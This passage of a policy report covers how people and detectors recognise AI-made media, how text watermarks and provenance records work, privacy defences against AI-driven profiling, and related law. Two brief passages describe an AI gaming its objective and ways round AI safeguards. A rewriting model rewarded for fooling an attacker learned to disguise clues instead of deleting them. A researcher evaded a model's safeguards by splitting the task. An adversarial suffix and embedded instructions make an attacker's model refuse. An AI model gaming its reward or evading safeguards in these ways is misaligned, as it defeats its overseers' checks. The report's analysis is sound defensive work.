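Readers of propaganda also aren't warned that the text may be AI-written. In one small study in Ramos's review, women who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. Truthful text seems especially hard to recognise as AI-written. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people recognised the origin of 58.6% of fake AI-written texts but only 44.6% of truthful ones. Propaganda can include truthful text too. Much of the filler on DCWeekly, the Russian propaganda site, retold real news.

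The table also includes results from three 2025 papers: *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* on images, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid) on voices, and *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim) on video.

| Material | AI-made items recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, readers who rarely write with AI | 57% | 48% |
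| Articles, readers who often write with AI | 93% | 96% |
| Images | 76% | 74% |
| Voices | 61% | 67% |
| Silent video clips | 57% | 64% |

The result for images depends heavily on which pictures are used. The 76% figure comes from a set that included some images with faults almost everyone noticed. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 difficult cases, and its 165 participants averaged 54%. Propagandists also discard their bad drafts, so 54% is probably the better guide.

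People can be worse than chance at recognising AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested volunteers on faces from StyleGAN3, an older generator. Ordinary volunteers recognised about 31% of the generated faces as fake, while super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, recognised 41%. Five minutes of training on typical faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, raised these figures to 51% and 64%. But the ordinary volunteers improved partly because they became more willing to answer "fake", and overall they were still no better than chance. The training also depends on faults that a newer generator may not produce.

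Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. They played listeners a real clip and a cloned clip of the same person without telling them that some voices might be artificial. About 80% of the time, listeners thought both clips were of the same person. In a separate test, people judged longer clips more accurately, so a 40-second call may be easier to recognise as fake than the clips in the experiment, which averaged five seconds.

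How well people recognise AI-made video depends on how it was generated. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from a still picture but only 43% of clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Viewers called 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-made, which is less than half of everything they saw. This suggests a slight tendency to assume videos are real, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tend to assume they are synthetic.

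*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall accuracy, 62.5%, among 973 Americans who watched clips that included output from Sora 2 and Veo 3. On average, participants predicted their own scores well but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more confident in their answers than their results justified were also more willing to share the clips. The study can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it suggests that the people most likely to share a fake would not stop to check it.

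### Text detectors and a million posts

A text detector usually learns from examples written by people and by models, then gives each new text a score. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing. On a platform with a million human posts, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If the platform also has 10,000 posts from an AI-assisted campaign and the detector catches 90% of them, 9,000 of its 19,000 flags are correct.

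The best detectors now do much better than 1%. The table draws on *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) and *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). Pangram is a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon is a general-purpose model given only a written request to judge each text.

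| Detector | Human texts tested | Wrongly flagged | Same rate in a million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open detector, on web pages | 20,100 | 1,593 | about 79,000 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, on scientific abstracts | 5,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Pangram 4, on web pages | 20,100 | 2 | about 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, on mixed documents | 9,687 | 1 | about 100 |
| Pangram 4.1, on mixed documents | 9,687 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 9,687, or about 300 in a million. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be 15,000 false flags in a million. The mixed documents also averaged 751 words across the whole collection, and a 40-token post gives a detector far less text to analyse.

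A detector's error rate also depends on which verdicts its user accepts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" ones as AI. Older detectors also made far more mistakes on text by people writing in a second language.

Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts that a model had written from its own ideas. The general-purpose models could also explain their verdicts, and they cost less than Pangram. GPT-6.1 Sol checked 1,000 documents for $27, compared with $376 for Pangram. But checking a document with Sol still costs roughly 50 times as much as writing one of the same length with GPT-6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth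 of a cent. A platform would therefore do better to check suspicious accounts than every post.

Language models can often identify which company's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from eight other developers. It usually attributed texts from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Investigators who relied on such a guess could blame the wrong company. The same method is a surveillance tool. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous conference reviews from 2020.

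### Rewritten text and new models

Detectors have more trouble when a model rewrites something a person wrote. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of fully AI-written texts but 81.2% of human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. The rate for ProseLens, a trained detector, fell from 93.4% to 48.2%. Some of the edits changed only a few words, so not every miss is a serious failure. The weakness still matters, because DCWeekly rewrote other people's articles.

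Detectors can also fail on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. When trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models, it usually still caught more than 85%, but it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Another detector, Pangram 3.3.2, wrongly flagged only one human abstract but also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

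One remedy is to run a separate detector for every model and flag a text if any detector identifies it as AI-made. The false alarms then add up, as false matches do when face recognition software searches a large database. If 23 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and their mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be 20.6%. In practice the mistakes partly overlapped, and the combination wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

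Image detectors are further behind. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve of them, some of which are versions of the same program. The best scored 99.7% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator. On OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, none scored above 76.4%, and the worst got 48.6%. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), one detector of fake scientific figures recognised 95% of those from a GPT model but 12% of those from Google's Banana model. The most accurate detector in that test fell to around 70% after ordinary image compression, which happens to most uploaded pictures.

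Platforms could instead look for manipulative writing, whether a person or a model produced it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked models to recognise persuasive writing. F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were about 20% lower when a model had rewritten the text to make its persuasion subtler. Blatant AI-written persuasion was easier to spot than human-written persuasion. Even a perfect persuasion detector would be of limited use, because honest campaigners also write persuasively.

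### How a text watermark works

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the generator leaves a signal on purpose. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method for text in 2023. Before the model chooses each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word to select a random share γ of the vocabulary, which it calls green. (In practice the units are tokens.) It then adds a small bonus δ to the score of every green word. If word *k* has score sₖ, its new probability is

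p(k) = exp(sₖ + δGₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + δGⱼ)

where Gₖ is 1 for a green word and 0 for any other. Suppose two words fit a sentence equally well and only one is green. With δ = 2, the model picks the green word 88% of the time. After "Rio de", where only one word really fits, the bonus changes almost nothing. Quotations, computer code and close translations therefore carry a weaker mark than free prose.

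A reader notices nothing, because the green list changes at every word. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words, without needing the model. If a text has *T* words and *g* of them are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the normal size of chance variation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should have about 50 green words, give or take 6. A text with 90 has a z of about 6.5, which fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would reach.

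Editing weakens the signal. If a person changes enough words to reduce the count to 70, z falls to about 3.3, a score that about one in a thousand unmarked texts would reach by chance. A platform that accepted this score as proof would wrongly flag around 1,000 of every million human posts of that length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which would avoid most of those mistakes but miss the edited text.

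Detection also depends on the length of the text. If 45% of words are green, as in the unedited example, z is about 0.46 × √T. A 40-word post has a z of only 2.9, too low for a firm verdict. But an investigator who suspects that one operation wrote 50 such posts can test them together, and the combined 2,000 words have a z of about 21. Text watermarks should therefore work better for exposing a network of accounts than for judging a single post.

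Google watermarks text from Gemini with SynthID, a different method based on the same principle. In 2024 it reported that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a trial with nearly 20 million responses. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but had not released it. The Wall Street Journal reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

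### Marks in pictures and signed records

An image watermark hides its signal in small changes to the pixels. Developers can train one network to add a pattern that people can't see, and another to find it after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the picture. Google's SynthID began as an image watermark of this kind and now also covers audio and video, including Veo 3's clips. By late 2025, Google said it had marked more than 20 billion items.

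Another approach is to attach provenance data, a signed record of the file's history. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The camera or image generator calculates a short digital fingerprint of the picture, adds details such as the device and date, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the record unless the editing software adds a new signed entry.

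OpenAI attaches these records to its images and to Sora videos. Google's Pixel 10 phones and some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras can sign real photographs. Signing real photographs may prove more useful than labelling AI-made images, since newspapers have good reason to keep the record intact and propagandists don't. It could also help answer a politician who dismisses genuine footage as fake. But a signature only shows where a file came from, not whether the scene was staged, and the camera can also be at fault. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that was not a genuine photograph.

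Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include them, and many platforms delete them when processing an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it. One can therefore infer almost nothing about a file from a missing record. A watermark survives copying better because it is part of the picture, but heavy editing can weaken it. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content.

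Watermarks and records are less effective with open-weight models, because the software that runs a model usually adds them, and anyone who controls that software can leave them out. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the model's weights, but further training can weaken it. Watermarks and records will mostly identify content from people who use commercial products and don't try to hide that the content is AI-made. That still includes some propagandists, judging by how many have published text with a chatbot's stray remarks left in.

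### Do labels change minds?

Even if a platform detects AI-made posts and labels them "AI-generated", the label may not make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

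The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change their support, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label could still have reduced the messages' effect on support by up to about 1.7 points, or 18%. The label also called the model an expert, and the messages contained sound arguments on subjects that few people felt strongly about. A label on a faked photograph might do more, because the reader then learns that the event may never have happened.

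Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive when told that an AI had written them, and another in which being told this barely reduced the persuasiveness of messages matched to the reader's personality. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling only some content can also mislead people. In a 2020 study of fact-checking, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

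Warnings about an AI's purpose look more promising. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Attitudes in the warned groups shifted 48.1% less than in the unwarned groups. In the second of the two experiments, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no clear benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

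The two findings are compatible. Gallegos and colleagues identified a message's author, while Orchinik and Rand warned people that the author might be manipulating them. Everyone in the chatbot experiments presumably knew they were talking to a machine, so that knowledge alone had not protected them. The volunteers answered straight after the conversation, so the protection may not last, and a warning seen every day may become less effective. The warning could also make people resist accurate arguments. A covert operation will not display it, so a platform or chatbot company would have to.

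### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Under a deal that Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026, systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this duty. The European Commission's original proposal, made in November 2025, would have given them until February 2027. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

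People and organisations that use these systems professionally have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake news site could claim to have such an editor, and DCWeekly invented its journalists. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt from both duties.

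A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. According to its first draft, from December 2025, no single technique is good enough, so companies should combine signed data with an invisible watermark. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but it can't stop a user outside Europe from removing the mark.

The United States has no general federal law on labelling AI content. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer the public a free tool for checking them. The act does not cover text. From January 2027, large platforms in California must show users any provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. These rules address the failure in The Washington Post's test. From 2028,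 makers of new cameras and phones must offer signed records.

China's labelling rules are broader and came into force earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that could mislead the public, as well as hidden data in the file. Platforms must check for that data and label a post as suspected AI content if they find other signs that AI made it. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The Chinese state monitors its critics, and the authorities could use these records to identify people who received unlabelled content.

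Other laws can punish the deception itself. Barrington and colleagues recount that the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls was fined $6 million and the company that transmitted them paid $1 million. Neither penalty depended on a missing AI label. In February 2024 the US communications regulator also ruled that automated calls with AI-made voices need the recipient's consent, like other calls with artificial voices.

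## Which privacy protections limit automated surveillance?

Privacy protections can limit automated surveillance at four points: before anyone records the data, before the data reach other people, when someone searches them, and when someone acts on the results. Labels and watermarks help people judge a model's output, but they don't protect people whose posts a model reads.

### Recording less

The surest protection is not to record something, because no later improvement in AI can extract information that was never recorded. A shop that only wants to know how busy it is can use a camera that outputs only a count of customers, so there is no footage to search later for a man in a red coat. Deleting footage early also helps. A shop that keeps recordings for seven days instead of 90 has about 8% as much footage to search.

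Zhang and colleagues describe Life-Tags, a system that stores words for what a camera saw instead of the pictures. Words reveal less than pictures, but a year of tags such as "hospital" and "church" would still reveal a good deal.

### Blurring faces

Many people in ImageNet's pictures just happened to be in the shot. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured their faces and found that recognition accuracy fell by at most 1.0%. A developer training a model to recognise objects such as forklifts can therefore obscure faces with little loss of accuracy.

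Models trained on the blurred images adapted to four other tasks as well as models trained on the unblurred images did. One of those tasks was classifying the attributes of faces, so while blurring protects the people in the collection, it doesn't stop anyone from using the finished model on other people.

Blurring can also leave faces identifiable, because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which preserves some of the original information. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks trained on faces blurred with YouTube's tool could pick the right person out of 40 more than half the time, when guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. YouTube had suggested using the tool to share protest footage without exposing activists. This task is much easier than identifying a stranger in a city, but the police may well have a list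 of suspects that short.

Covering a face with a solid rectangle removes it completely but leaves the person's clothes, companions and room visible. In the everyday videos that Zhang and colleagues studied, models' guesses about income depended on the surrounding objects, so hiding the person would not have prevented those guesses.

### Personal data in training sets

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) propose removing personal data from the training sets of commercial models that militaries may use. They are concerned with intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which they think policymakers have neglected in favour of hypothetical chemical and nuclear risks.

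Khlaaf and colleagues note that commercial models learn from personal information that developers scrape or buy, and that armed forces then adapt these models for military work. Even if the weights are secret, adversaries can use the same commercial models and can sometimes extract training data through ordinary queries. The researchers conclude that military systems and personal data may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. They cite Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender as a warning of the harm that errors with personal data can cause, but acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models.

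Cleaning the training data would reduce what a model memorizes about people, which would help because some open-weight models in the AgentDoxx test could name people without searching the web. But in most of the surveillance cases, the operator supplied the personal data with the request. GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne using general knowledge of where drivers make hook turns, which is not personal data. The proposal to separate military systems from commercial models would do more to limit this kind of use, although it would not affect the police or private companies.

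### Rewriting text before posting it

People who want to post in public can try to remove clues about themselves first. Ordinary redaction tools look for names, addresses and similar items, but miss clues that depend on context. If a writer mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now, hiding only one of those numbers doesn't conceal the writer's age, because readers can work it out from the other.

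*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to anonymize text using two language models. The first guesses the writer's personal attributes and explains its reasoning. The second rewrites the passages that revealed those attributes. The models repeat these steps until the first can no longer guess the attributes or they reach a set number of rounds.

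Two later papers test refinements of this method. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, also identify the words that the attacking model relies on. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, train a small model to run the whole method on the user's own computer, because sending private text to an AI company to anonymise it already discloses it. The table shows how often an attacking model correctly guessed attributes such as age, location and income.

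| Test | Original text | Commercial redaction tool | Rewritten using a large model | Most private version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit profiles, Staab and colleagues | 86.7% | 66.3% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| Synthetic comments, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 62.0% | 61.0% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| Harder synthetic comments, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | 78.1% | 73.4% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Synthetic profiles, Yan and colleagues | 70.6% | – | 41.9% | 33.9% |

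Rewriting works much better than redaction, and people prefer the result. In a study by Staab and colleagues, 50 participants considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the redacted ones. Each round of rewriting with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

The cost in meaning grows with the protection. On a scale where 1 means that the text kept its full meaning, the comments rewritten with Claude scored 0.76. The version that cut correct guesses to 19.5% scored only 0.42. It still read smoothly, but a writer might not recognise the point they had been trying to make. (Language models gave these scores, so they are only a rough guide.)

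Protection also varies widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. After three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, the attacker correctly named the writer's city only 1.3% of the time but the country 46.1% of the time. Even the most private version in *GRASP* reduced correct guesses about income only from 56.1% to 53.6%. Attributes with few possible values are hard to hide because an attacker can always guess. Rewriting should therefore protect people better against a stalker looking for an address than against an organisation sorting them into broad groups. None of these tests covered political views, which a security bureau may care about most.

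A rewritten text may also be safe only from the model that checked it. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model for making the attacker guess wrongly, it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, and a stronger attacker recovered more of the information. They got better protection by penalising the model whenever the attacker guessed confidently, whether the guess was right or wrong. A post can stay online for decades, and future models may be stronger attackers than today's.

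Small risks also add up across posts, so someone who posts often can still reveal their home city even if rewriting makes each post safer. Suppose each post has a 5% chance of revealing the city, and rewriting reduces this to 1%. If the posts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 posts reveals it falls from 99% to 63%.

### False details and hidden instructions

*Say Something Else* (2026) compares ways to protect private details in messages across seven models. It reports that replacing a detail with a false one kept 98.5% of the usefulness of an unprotected message, while leaving it out kept 86.6%. Making the detail vaguer did worse than either on a combined score of privacy and usefulness. However, the situation accounted for 98.4% of the variation in that score and the strategy for only 1.0%, so no strategy is a reliable fix. Replacing details also gives readers false information.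 Changing the name of a home town may be harmless, but a patient who changes the name of a drug could mislead someone who needs advice.

Yan and colleagues tried adding a specially chosen string of text to the end of a post, leaving the rest unchanged, to make the attacker's model refuse to answer. The rate of correct guesses fell from around 50% to below 7% for several open-weight models. Finding the string requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could not use this method against GPT-4o or Gemini. An analyst who notices the strange ending can also delete it.

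*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines the related problem of hiding one's identity from the company running a chatbot. Some services forward a user's requests without the account details. The paper reports substantial risks of re-identification when the company can still read the requests, and changing the writing style did not help. Its own defence adds instructions for the attacker's model to the text, but an attacker who checks for such instructions can get around it.

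### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A method *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, the published result would have been almost as likely without that person's data.

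Suppose a city wants to publish how many residents visited an addiction clinic last year. The true number is 412, including a woman named Ana. The city's software adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, this changes the count by 2 on average, or about half a percent, so the city might publish 414. Ana's presence changes the true count by only 1, so no published figure can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with her as without her. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance she had visited could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the published figure.

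The protection weakens if the city publishes more figures from the same data. With ten such counts, the values of ε add up to 5, and the limit rises from 1.65 to about 148. In the worst case, the neighbour could then become 99% sure. A publisher therefore has to set a maximum total ε in advance and stop publishing figures from the data once they reach it.

This works because the planners need only the total, not information about Ana. People who read her posts want to know what she has to say. Under the same rule, the published text of a post would have to be almost as likely if she had written something completely different, so it would tell her readers almost nothing.

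Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about k-anonymity, an older standard that requires each record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Both frameworks were designed for structured databases, and neither accounts for a model that reads ordinary writing and reasons about it. Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits what the model memorises about the people in its training data but does little to stop it from inferring facts from new text.

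### Making bulk collection harder

Platforms can make even public posts harder to copy in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how much data each user can download, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports.

The Reddit users in the profiling experiment by Du and colleagues had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. If a platform limited each account to reading 10,000 posts a day, one account could copy about 12 such histories a day and would need 857 days to copy 10,000 of them. With 100 accounts it would take nine days, and verifying those accounts at ten cents each would cost $10. The limit would stop a curious individual but not an organisation, unless the platform noticed the accounts working together. It would also hinder researchers who study influence operations.

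AI companies could watch for attempts to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this too, because each step of their method, such as summarising a profile, looks like ordinary use. Another researcher, Li, had already got around a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

Before releasing data, organisations can test it by asking an AI agent to identify the people in it. Anthropic published a partly redacted set of interviews with scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran such an agent on the interviews of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and it appears to have identified nine correctly.

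Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer provide meaningful protection. People who used them were relying on the high cost of an investigation, which has fallen sharply, and each new detail they post makes a match more likely. The conclusion is stronger for a username kept for years than for an account used once. In the film-forum test, the method rarely linked people who had discussed only one film. A short-lived account that never mentions the owner's job or town probably still gives useful protection against this kind of search, though that protection may not last.

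### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of surveillance since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but the new prohibitions concern fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The table summarises three surveillance bans from the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

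| What the Act bans | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Building or expanding face recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras | Covers only untargeted scraping |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric data, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
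| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allows searches for missing people and certain victims, prevention of an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes |

Police who want to use an exception for live identification need a national law that allows it, an assessment of the effects on people's rights, and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. That rule would have helped people whom American police arrested after a false face match.

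Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) gives these figures for the new bans in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and the same maximum applies to the older ones.

The Act classes many police systems not covered by the bans as "high-risk" and subjects them to duties such as testing and record-keeping. But *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the July amendment postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. Law enforcement is among the affected areas, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

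The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias. They may do so only when other data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This is a sensible compromise, since a company can't easily check whether its system treats groups equally without knowing which group people belong to.

Data protection law is broader than the AI Act and has a longer record of enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database from pictures on the internet. Several European regulators imposed large fines on the company between 2022 and 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Dutch regulator's fine was €30.5 million.

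When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said Clearview had not changed its behaviour and said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. Signal Census reports that in Britain, Clearview at first won its argument that the law did not cover its activities, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision. The fines against Clearview all predate the AI Act's ban on face scraping, so they show little about how well the ban will work.

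### American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home or read private messages. Courts have traditionally given much less protection to what a person does in public or to information a person has given to a company. The Supreme Court increased protection for some company-held information in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records.

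Government agencies have also bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, arguing that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to information that anyone can buy. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Montana adopted its own restrictions in 2025.

Consumer protection law has limited some sellers of location data. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission acted against the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold location data to government contractors. The proposed order banned them from selling sensitive location data but made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it protected people much less from the government than from advertisers.

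A 2024 executive order restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to countries such as China. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover AI models trained on such data. The order is also meant to keep the data from foreign governments, so it doesn't limit what American agencies do with it.

### Typed searches of video

The EU AI Act's ban on live identification does not apply when police search a month of recorded footage for "a man in a red coat carrying a ladder", because the footage is not live. A live alert for red coats would probably also fall outside the ban, because the software compares the picture with a phrase rather than with a known person's biometric data.

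The EU AI Act's ban on inferring opinions from biometric data probably doesn't cover a search for people wearing a party's badge. The search reveals their political opinions, but a badge is not part of anyone's body. The European Commission also interprets the ban as covering the categorisation of individuals, not groups, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Software that estimates the religious make-up of a crowd might therefore be lawful under the Act.

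Behaviour is a harder case. Zhang and colleagues argue that vision-language models infer personal attributes partly from sequences of actions in a video. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, which could cover the way someone walks, but it is much less clear that the definition covers which shops they visit.

European data protection law still applies to typed searches of footage that shows identifiable people. Police must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, but EU rules do not require a judge to approve each search in advance. The AI Act does require this for live face recognition, though the two methods may differ little for a person whom police follow from camera to camera.

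### Bulk reading of public posts

Laws on intercepting communications protect private messages, so they offer little help to someone whose public posts a model has read. The most relevant rule in the AI Act is its ban on social scoring, which forbids rating people over time by their social behaviour or inferred characteristics if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. An agency that denied someone a housing permit because of a low loyalty score would probably break this rule, but an analyst who only kept the score on file might not.

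The Act also bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

The GDPR gives political opinions and religious beliefs extra protection, except when people have clearly made them public themselves, for example by posting "I vote Green". This exception does not cover a party preference that a model infers from someone's posts about music, because the person never published that preference. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly can get the same protection as data which state it, so an inferred political opinion may have stronger legal protection than one the person has announced.

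A separate data protection directive covers European police and has a similar exception for public information. Neither that directive nor the AI Act covers national security, so they would not stop an intelligence service from reading everyone's posts. They also have little effect on a security bureau in China or Iran.

In the United States, police generally don't need a warrant to read public posts, either themselves or with a model. The best argument for treating mass analysis differently comes from a case about aerial photography. Baltimore police had hired planes to photograph most of the city for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment because officers could combine the pictures with other information to reconstruct people's movements over several days.

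The same reasoning could apply to a typed search across hundreds of street cameras, and perhaps to a file compiled from thousands of posts, although people choose to publish those. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, and Baltimore had ended the flights before the court issued it.
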